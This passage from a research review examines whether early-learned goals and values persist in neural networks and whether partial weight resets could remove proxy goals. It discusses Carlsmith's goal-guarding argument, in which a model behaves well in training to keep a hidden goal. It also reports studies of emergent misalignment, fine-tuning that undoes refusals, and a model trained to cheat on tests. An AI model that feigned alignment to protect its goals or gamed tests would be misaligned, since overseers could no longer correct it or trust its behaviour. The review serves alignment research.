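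Some supporters see this persistence as useful because developers could try to instil a good value early and rely on it to last. But periodic resets could erase a good early goal as easily as a bad one.

Critics object that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. They also expect broad training to remove many early proxies. As the range of tasks grows, fewer proxies earn high reward on all of them, and training selects against the rest. The second objection is weaker for agents that can avoid the tasks on which their proxy fails.

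### Behaving well in order to keep a goal

The hardest case is the one that Ngo and colleagues describe, in which a model understands its training and behaves well in order to keep its goal. Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, examines the argument for expecting this. It needs three assumptions:

- The model has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, so it generally benefits if future models share that goal.
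- Good behaviour in training helps preserve the goal, or at least something close to it.
- The model expects future models with that goal to have enough influence to make the strategy worthwhile.

Carlsmith calls a strict version of the second assumption the crystallization hypothesis, which holds that a model's goals stop changing once it adopts this strategy. This reasoning depends on viewing the model as a goal joined to a general ability to achieve goals. If the model already directs that ability at earning reward, training can improve the ability, but changing the goal would not increase reward. In a looser version, the goal still changes, but too little to defeat the model's purpose.

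Carlsmith doubts the strict version because goals and abilities may not separate cleanly. In one thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. During that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. Even an altruist who tried as hard as possible would probably come to care about bricks, and might or might not stay altruistic enough to give the money away.

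A goal might also drift. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that many long-term goals would motivate the same good behaviour in training. A model's goal could therefore change from making paperclips to making staples without any loss of reward.

Regularisation, which in its common forms favours smaller weights or simpler solutions, could drive this drift. One form, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. If the fraction is 0.001%, a weight that receives no other updates falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 updates and to less than 0.005% after a million. Regularisation might slowly favour a simpler goal that produces the same behaviour. It might be simpler still for the model to pursue reward directly, without a separate long-term goal. On this argument, a model could lose its goal even while trying to keep it.

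The main reply is that pursuing reward may not be simpler. The network would need to represent reward, whereas a goal that uses concepts it already has might add little complexity. Drift might also stop once it reached a sufficiently simple goal, even a bad one. The same pressure toward simplicity could turn an intended goal into a simpler proxy. The dispute is hard to settle without knowing how networks encode goals.

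### Does training history determine the result?

Most of these routes require path dependence, which means that the final model is sensitive to the order and details of its training as well as to the total data it has seen. Alignment researchers disagree about how strong path dependence is.

Those who expect strong path dependence think features learned early can remove the need for others that would do the same job, so training may settle into one of several stable solutions. Others expect path dependence to be weak, with later training wiping out early circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. They point to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns a general rule that replaces the memorised answers.

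If path dependence is weak, resets would be unnecessary. If there are several stable solutions, the size of the reset could matter a great deal. Training might undo a small reset and return the network to its old solution, while a large enough reset could push it into a different one.

One way to look for path dependence is to repeat training with different random seeds, which usually determine the initial weights and the order of the data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that image classifiers with an average accuracy of 94.42% could exceed 95% with a lucky seed. But in one set of runs, the network that did best on half of the test pictures was no better than average on the other half.

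Training runs with similar accuracy can still differ in other ways. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity faded quickly. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures would also be a poor guide to goals, since a proxy goal and an intended goal lead to the same behaviour in ordinary situations.

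Brown and Young offer more direct evidence about goals. They scored versions of their model by how far its predictions were from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better. The full model scored 0.151, a version that ignored the order of the training stages scored 0.153, and a version that considered only the last stage scored 0.204. Early training clearly mattered, but coming first made little difference. This is discouraging for resets, whose distinctive effect is to remove the advantage of coming first. However, the study used only one seed for each training sequence.

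There may be no general answer, because path dependence varies between training processes. An overview in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) describes language model pretraining runs as broadly stable across seeds, apart from some outliers. But the results of fine-tuning BERT, an early Google language model, varied substantially.

Developers may be able to choose how path-dependent training is. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), a small network learned modular arithmetic quickly, and in about the same time with every random seed, after researchers lowered the learning rate and added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activity. Conversely, when they removed two stabilising components from an image classifier and trained it with 40 different seeds, the runs split between a fast and a slow path to good performance on new data. These experiments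 didn't test what goals networks end up with, but they suggest that developers might reduce path dependence without erasing any weights.

### What each route predicts for a reset

If a proxy survives because too little data contradicts it, a reset alone should do little to remove it, since the reset weights would be trained on the same 99-to-1 mixture.

Resets should help most when later learning has built on features that serve the proxy, provided the resets reach the layers containing those features. Even then, new data might account for much of the improvement. In the simplified colour-and-shape model, training on red diamonds and red crosses together gives red a value of 0.67 and each shape 0.33, whether or not a reset has first erased what the agent learned from diamonds alone. New data can be less effective in real networks. Correct data alone did not repair the classifiers of Igl and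 colleagues, so a reset could provide a benefit that better data does not.

A reset should somewhat help an agent that avoids contrary evidence, because it makes the agent's choices less predictable. If the agent went for the displaced coin in one in ten of the unusual episodes instead of one in 100, it would see that reward once in 1,000 episodes instead of once in 10,000. The benefit would be temporary unless the agent learned from those successes before returning to its old behaviour. A replay buffer full of old experience could make that learning harder.

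The effect of a reset on a model that guards its goal is still disputed. Good behaviour can protect a goal only from updates that depend on behaviour. A reset changes the chosen weights however the model behaves, so it might remove a goal that ordinary training would leave in place. But if goals and abilities overlap as much as Carlsmith suspects, a reset mild enough to preserve the model's abilities might also preserve its goal. Retraining would then reward good behaviour whatever the motive behind it. If goals drift anyway, the original might disappear without a reset, but neither drift nor a reset guarantees that the intended goal will replace it.

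## Do values and behaviours learned early in language models persist?

Several studies have followed what language models learn at one stage of training into later stages. They measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, what values it expresses when a question calls for an opinion, and how often its answers are misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers want. These measures are only indirect evidence about goals, and weaker than the evidence from CoinRun. Running past a coin shows what an agent pursues, but a model can pick the honest option from a list of two without having honesty as a goal.

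### Elasticity

A little more fine-tuning can often undo a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) attributes this to elasticity, the tendency of post-trained models to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. Elasticity includes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs, and rebound, a post-trained model's tendency to return towards that distribution. Rebound is faster the further post-training has moved the model from the original distribution.

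To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three parts of a dataset in turn, saving a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards), expecting training backwards to be easier. Across three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, three datasets and three pairs of copies, the error was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were as small as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also used different target answers, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

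In the rebound experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more examples in the first round scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off, and ended up lower. Rebound was stronger in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in copies of one small model with more pretraining.

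Ji and colleagues also derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of new data disturbs a trained model:

size of a dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ constant

If a model had seen 1,000 times as much data in pretraining as in safety training, the disturbance would worsen its fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as having learned all the datasets together, so it ignores the order of training. On this account, pretraining has the advantage because it uses more data, and would have it even if it did not come first, so a reset would not remove it.

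### Safety data at different points in pretraining

Experiments that vary when a model is trained on safety data come closer to testing the effect of data order. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until safety material was added after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. This material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, example refusals and, in some runs, a tag marking unsafe content.

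The researchers generated answers in two ways. One was ordinary sampling. The other, SafeBeam, develops ten possible continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the unsafe-content tag. The safest starting point depended on the method and on the test:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
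| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against attack text optimised for each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning, which had nothing to do with safety. The timing of safety data in pretraining may therefore affect how well refusals survive later training, but earlier starts also meant more safety data, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Under ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data from the start of pretraining (0%) weren't the safest, which is more surprising because they had seen the most of it.

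In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of training on an assistant's values the same and varied its timing. They wrote a set of principles for an assistant and had another model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents in the first person, as an assistant with those principles would. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others were trained on the same comments only in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining. All the models then went through the same post-training.

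Among the largest models, which had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, the token-zero model scored 19 percentage points higher than the midtraining model on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, and 14 points higher on hard questions about the principles. At 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the leads were about 4 and 7 points. When the researchers ranked the values behind the models' choices, truthfulness and justice came first in the token-zero models, while learning and creativity came first in the others.

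Midtraining alone, however, worked as well as token zero or slightly better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Refusals were also more fragile than values. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Scores on values fell too, but the token-zero models kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the drop in values scores.

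This is the best evidence so far that values from pretraining can outlast later training, though it doesn't show that they last because they were learned first. The token-zero model saw the comments throughout pretraining, so it had both early and late exposure, alongside every kind of text. A model that saw them only in the first tenth of pretraining would have been a better test of whether order matters. The lead on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same voice as the comments. With ordinary answers, the values learned in pretraining had little effect on the assistant's choices.

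### A small dose near the end

Late data did much better in *Alignment Pretraining*, where Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents, such as news stories and research papers, about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions about situations the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on questions from sources they did not cover.

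Much of the difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

The researchers also trained a model with the documents added only at the end of pretraining, in an extra 1 billion tokens. This model saw about a tenth as many documents as the model that had seen them throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Before post-training, however, the late documents had the larger effect.

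The results for documents about badly behaved AI systems are even harder to reconcile with the idea that early data has the most lasting influence. Including these documents throughout pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. Yet after post-training, that model chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained without synthetic documents. The harm lasted through post-training only when the researchers added such documents late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

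A late dose may have worked here but not on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas because Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems facing choices much like those in the test, while the comments in the other study were mostly about ordinary web pages. A model might learn a specific lesson quickly, even late in training, but need broader exposure to apply a value in unfamiliar situations. This is speculation, because the studies also differ in model size, data and tests, and neither repeated its main pretraining runs with different random seeds.

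Neither study shows entrenchment in the strict sense, because post-training did little to contradict what the models had learned. Tice and colleagues' post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety data mainly covered misuse and toxic content, whereas their test covered risks such as deception and power-seeking.

Tests straight after a training stage can also miss lasting effects. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models trained on general text, then music, then instructions. Some of them also saw music data in the first stage. The two groups performed about equally well on music after the second stage, but differed substantially after the third. These results concern performance in a subject area, but tests could miss a value or a goal in the same way.

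### Values set early in post-training

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that four models with 3 to 8 billion weights expressed during both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

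Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. In one model trained on real user conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on another dataset made it more supportive instead. Standard preference training then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

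The preference data explains much of this. The better and worse answers in each pair usually differed in style or length and hardly at all in the values they expressed, so training contained little evidence against the existing stance. To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They then compared three training methods:

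- PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, still left the stances almost unchanged.
- DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, strongly reinforced a stance that the model already tended to take. It moved the model only part of the way towards one that it rarely took.
- SIMPO, which stops pushing once the better answer is sufficiently more likely than the worse one, had a modest effect.

PPO's result has a simple cause. In this kind of training, the policy maximises

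reward − β × (distance from the supervised fine-tuned model)

where distance measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a smaller β, the stances moved more. The early values therefore persisted partly because the training objective held them in place, which is a different thing from a network being unable to learn new ones.

### How quickly can later training reverse a behaviour?

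Research on emergent misalignment seems to show that later training can very easily override what a model learned earlier. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as code with security flaws, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

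The correction was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Data from another domain may have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully reversing the narrow habit that caused it.

Other quick reversals may be partly an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round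 of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

Even a real reversal is ambiguous evidence about early learning. The bad behaviour in these experiments was the last thing the model had learned, after a long history of better behaviour. Its rapid disappearance could mean that recent data dominates, or that the model rebounded towards what it had learned earlier. To tell these apart, researchers would need to install the bad behaviour early, train the model on other things for a long time, and then try to correct it.

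### What remains after a correction

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Adding a formatting instruction that resembled the code data raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400. An unmodified GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction, so a small trace of the bad training had survived.

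Mixing good and bad data from the start left much more misaligned behaviour. When insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22.3% with the formatting instruction. The model had in effect learned to behave well except in one kind of context.

Retraining on early and late data together after a reset may therefore be risky. If the early data rewards bad behaviour in some context, the reset network could learn that behaviour again and confine it to that context. Ordinary training that ends with the good data might even leave less of the bad behaviour. I infer this from fine-tuning experiments without resets, and it applies less to a proxy goal whose early data was only ambiguous.

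He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well corrections hold up under further training. They taught a 20-billion-weight model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints that pointed to wrong answers. It did so in 70.3% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered correctly. They then suppressed the cheating in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, a standard reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and their own method, PEARL. PEARL also starts the model partway through answers that are already going wrong and rewards it for recovering.

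| Method | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The last two columns don't prove that the old habit was still there. The cheating model had originally learned from 2,000 examples too, and relearning from the same number brought back only part of the behaviour, though the training settings may have differed. With the unrelated examples, the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% could be a return towards the model's original tendency, since it followed the hints in 26.1% of such cases before anyone taught it to cheat.

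PEARL's advantage was larger against emergent misalignment from insecure code. Supervised fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but the rate rose to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, it stayed below 2%. PEARL was not always the most durable method, though. In a model with 4 billion weights that had learned to cheat, supervised fine-tuning held up better against further training on 2,000 new examples of cheating. The choice of method can therefore considerably affect how well a correction lasts, even without weight resets.

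### Which kind of persistence could a reset affect?

The timing experiments show that the earliest data doesn't always have the most influence. Exposure throughout pretraining worked better on unfamiliar dilemmas, but a small amount of late exposure was nearly enough for Tice and colleagues' test. It also matters for a reset whether a behaviour was learned in pretraining or in early post-training.

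Moving a post-trained model's weights part of the way back to their values at the end of pretraining should weaken stances that the model picked up in supervised fine-tuning. But it would not remove any tendencies that the model learned in pretraining, and might make them reappear in the model's behaviour. Resetting weights to random values instead could erase those tendencies, but could also erase knowledge that post-training would not restore.

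Even a stance learned early in post-training might return after a reset. If preference training still penalised distance from the old fine-tuned model, it would pull the reset model back towards that stance. To prevent this, engineers would have to change that reference model too, and use preference data in which the better and worse answers express different values.

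## How do partial resets work, and what do they restore?

Whether a reset could remove a goal depends on which weights it changes and how the network then regains its abilities. Researchers have developed four main methods.

| Method | What it erases | What carries knowledge across |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialise the last layers | Everything in those layers | The earlier layers and the replay buffer |
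| Shrink and perturb | Part of every weight | The rest of every weight |
| Replace little-used units | A few units that hardly affect the output | All the other units |
| Distil into a new network | Every weight | The old network's outputs, which the new one imitates |

Partial reset methods were developed to improve agents' scores and classifiers' accuracy, so any effect on goals has to be inferred.

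### New layers, old experience

After each reset, Nikishin and colleagues continue training as before, with no special retraining phase. The agent keeps collecting experience and updating on samples from its replay buffer, and those updates train the reset layers.

They tested three agents. SPR learns to play Atari games from a small amount of experience. SAC, the algorithm from the heavy-priming experiment, controls simulated robots using readings such as joint positions, and DrQ controls them using images.

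| Agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. For Atari, 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player. The gains were 26%, 31% and 34%, but they were uneven. SPR's average score rose in 18 of the 26 games and fell in the other eight, including Pong, where it went from 2.1 to −9.0.

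The best reset depth also varied. Resetting all of SPR's network noticeably damaged its performance, while SAC could relearn everything. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that much of what an Atari agent learns is in the features it extracts from the screen, which are harder to relearn than features of joint positions. If so, only shallow resets are practical for the systems with the most valuable early layers, and shallow resets are the least likely to reach the features behind a proxy goal.

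### What the buffer makes possible

The scores above compare each agent at its best settings with and without resets. For SAC, those settings were different. Without resets it did best with one update per step of experience, and with resets it did best with nine. Holding the other settings at their defaults shows where the benefit comes from:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
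|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. At one update per step, the score was lower with resets, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Resets mainly allowed the agent to make many more updates on the same experience without breaking down.

Resets also did little for agents that were already learning well. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, SAC succeeded consistently without resets. With resets, its performance dropped after each one and returned to the old level within a few thousand steps. On harder tasks, such as making a humanoid run, it recovered and then exceeded its earlier performance.

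The quick recovery depended on the buffer, and without it DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. Nikishin and colleagues compare the buffer to a model of the world. After a reset, the agent loses its old behavior but keeps a record of what that behavior led to.

One of their examples shows that a reset can help an agent use rare evidence it already has. DrQ had to swing up a pole attached to a cart and received reward only when it succeeded. In one run without resets, it learned nothing, even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. This result may not carry over to correcting goals, because this agent's critic had collapsed and it was earning almost nothing. An agent with a proxy goal would be earning reward on the other 98% of its attempts, and a reset network would learn from those successes too.

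The contents of the buffer would also matter. Suppose that halfway through a run, CoinRun starts placing the coin somewhere else in 10% of levels. Immediately after the change, a buffer that keeps everything contains almost no levels with a moved coin, so a reset would mostly lead the agent to learn to go right again. By the end of the run, such levels make up 5% of the buffer. If the buffer kept only recent experience, as DrQ's did, the share could reach 10% much sooner. Engineers should therefore delay a reset meant to correct a goal until the buffer contains enough contrary evidence, or sample that evidence more often.

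### What was wrong with the old network?

Nikishin and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the benefit. DrQ did almost equally well when each reset restored its original random weights, so the benefit didn't come from replacing unlucky starting values. Ordinary regularisation didn't substitute for resets. A penalty on large weights reduced SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced it to 219.

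It is still uncertain how much of the repair involves early experience. Hussing and colleagues traced much of the damage from heavy priming to runaway value estimates, which resets also fix. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) examined both explanations in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* by adding random noise to SAC's observations or actions in three robot tasks. Observation noise should average out over many samples, but only if the agent weights early and late samples equally.

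Full resets every 200,000 steps, with the buffer kept, improved performance on the two harder tasks. Across the tasks, their relative advantage grew as the observations became noisier. This is consistent with resets reducing excessive reliance on early samples, though Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test this mechanism directly. In the most difficult noisy settings, failures came mainly from runaway value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. As with heavy priming, the repair of such faults is little evidence of how resets affect goals.

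### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, considered systems that receive new data every day. Updating yesterday's network takes less computation than training a new one, but it can give worse results. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It classified 51.7% of new images correctly, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from the start, though both fitted their training data. Even a few passes through the first half somewhat reduced the final accuracy on new images.

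Their remedy was to shrink all the weights and add a little noise before each new round of training. *When Does Re-initialization Work? (2022)* writes this as

new weight = λ × current weight + γ × fresh weight

where λ and γ are numbers between 0 and 1, and the fresh weight comes from a newly initialised network. Take a current weight of 0.50 and a fresh weight of −0.20. With λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.01, the new weight is 0.300 − 0.002 = 0.298. In some versions λ and γ add up to 1, so γ would be 0.4 and the new weight would be 0.300 − 0.080 = 0.220.

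Ash and Adams gave a classifier 1,000 more images in each round. With λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, it matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy. Shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem.

The method preserves much of what the network has learned. Ash and Adams prove that shrinking the weights doesn't change which answer gets the highest score in a simple network that has no constant terms and uses rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If the weights in a three-layer network are multiplied by λ = 0.6, every output score is multiplied by 0.6³ = 0.216. If the scores for two options differ by 3, the higher-scoring option has a probability of 95%. After shrinking, the difference is 0.648 and that option's probability is 66%.

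Shrinking the weights alone would therefore make an agent with a proxy goal less decisive without changing what it prefers. Any change in preference would have to come from the noise and the later training.

Shrinking the weights might even weaken the evidence against the proxy at first. Suppose a classifier gives the proxy's answer 95% probability in every case, and that answer is right in 99 cases out of 100. Each example pushes on the output with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. The one exception pushes with strength 0.95 and each of the other 99 with 0.05, so the exception supplies about 16% of the total. If shrinking lowers the probability of the proxy's answer to 66%, the strengths become 0.66 and 0.34, and the exception's share falls to about 2%.

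When a network is trained further without shrinking its weights, new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones. Shrinking the weights makes the gradients more equal, which Ash and Adams consider a likely reason the method works. This balance may help the network find better features for all its data. Correcting a goal is different because the unusual examples need to have more influence than the others.

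### Agents without a buffer

Many reinforcement-learning agents have no replay buffer. PPO, for example, updates on the experience it has just collected and then discards it. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested several remedies on PPO agents that collected jewels in small mazes. They divided training into rounds, with 100 levels in each. Between rounds, they rearranged the pixels, replaced the levels or added new ones.

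Re-initialising the final layer did not prevent plasticity loss under any of these changes. A gentler form of shrink and perturb, applied continuously, helped under all three. Re-initialising the final layer may have failed because plasticity loss came with larger weights and more dead units throughout the network, and the reset does not correct these in earlier layers. Without a buffer, there is also no stored experience for retraining the final layer.

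The result suggests that the findings for SAC and DrQ may not apply to other kinds of training. If an agent keeps no record of the situations in which its proxy goal failed, it has to encounter such situations again after the reset. Engineers could store a set of them to use after the reset, but these studies did not test that.

### Replacing units that do little

Resets can also be small and almost continuous. In continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, training proceeds as usual except that the algorithm occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It calculates a running average of each unit's utility:

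utility = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights totalling 0.5 has a utility of 0.05. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights totalling 3 has a utility of 6, so the algorithm would replace the first unit before the second. To replace a unit, the algorithm draws new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights. Because its utility also starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates.

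The algorithm replaces units slowly. In one experiment, it replaced a hundred-thousandth of the eligible units at each update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

In that experiment, a classifier learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. With ordinary training, its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed the deficit, while shrink and perturb only reduced it. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, but with continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

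*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar method called ReDo. It periodically checks for dormant units, whose average activity is at or below a chosen fraction of their layer's average. It replaces them in the same way, with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If the chosen fraction is zero, the replacement doesn't change the network's output. On 17 Atari games, with one update per step, an agent using ReDo outperformed one whose layers were periodically reset.

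Both methods are meant to restore the ability to learn without disturbing existing behaviour, which makes them poorly suited to removing a goal. Sokar and colleagues found that they could delete dormant units without affecting an agent's performance, so those units are unlikely to be what makes the agent run to the wall. At best, replacing them would provide spare capacity for learning to detect the coin, and later training would still have to make the agent act on what it detects.

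*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) applies continual backpropagation to robots that learn from a stream of experience, using a utility score that is higher for units with more room to change. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) found that replacing whole units can itself destabilise very long runs.

### Teaching a fresh network

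The fourth method replaces every weight. It relies on distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. In ITER, the method of Igl and colleagues, the process goes as follows:

1. Train an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Create a student with new random weights.
3. Train the student to match the agent's action probabilities and its estimates of future reward.
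4. Discard the old agent and continue training the student in its place.
5. Repeat.

During step 3, the student also learns from reward. The weight on imitation falls gradually to zero, so reward has more influence towards the end. In the main version, the teacher keeps training while the student learns from the same batches of data, so the student needs no extra experience. The teacher keeps choosing the actions until the student is ready to replace it. Igl and colleagues lengthened the distillation phase until performance no longer dropped at the switch.

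Igl and colleagues first tested ITER in Multiroom, where an agent crosses up to four rooms, opening doors to reach a goal. The layout changes every episode. ITER improved on PPO alone, especially in layouts with more rooms. They suggest that agents solve these harder layouts later, when earlier training has had more time to harm the network.

Imitation can remove that harm, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, where fresh students of damaged classifiers did as well on new images as undamaged networks. The teachers mislabeled only about 100 of the 50,000 training images, so the students learned from almost perfect labels, without the teachers' history of corrupted or missing data.

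An agent with a proxy goal would be a worse teacher. On ordinary CoinRun levels, going right is the correct behaviour, and a student that copied it wouldn't necessarily acquire the same goal. But on a level with a moved coin, the teacher would still go right, and the student would learn to copy that mistake. The reward signal could correct it, but the data would come from the teacher, which would seldom go for the coin. A replay buffer is better in this case because it stores the agent's actions and rewards, so a new network can learn from failures without imitating them. Engineers could combine distillation with a buffer of experiences that contradict the proxy goal, or leave levels with a moved coin out of the imitation step.

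### Better on new levels, no better in training

Igl and colleagues also tested ITER on six games from ProcGen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on other levels. On average, ITER improved test performance, both with PPO and with a method designed to help agents generalise.

In the game Climber, ITER raised performance on new levels without raising it on the training levels. This is the closest published result to a reset changing how a policy generalises. The agents trained with and without ITER would have looked equally good by training reward alone, but they behaved differently in situations they had not seen. Similarly, a policy that seeks the coin and one that goes right can earn the same training reward but behave differently in new situations.

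However, the new levels in Climber came from the same generator as the training levels and rewarded the same things, so the better agent may just have been more skilful at pursuing the same goal. A test for a change of goal would need levels where two goals that training rewarded equally call for different behaviour.

Igl and colleagues left out ProcGen's version of CoinRun because performance on new levels stopped improving after a brief jump at the start. They took this to mean that the game was either too hard or solvable with a very simple policy. Going right is such a policy, so CoinRun may have been the most informative game for studying goals.

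More recent work has looked at which data a student should learn from. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The arm's shoulder could be at two, four or eight positions on a circle around the target during training, and anywhere on that circle during testing. They distilled policies into single fresh networks and into ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are averaged.

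| Shoulder positions in training | Networks | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

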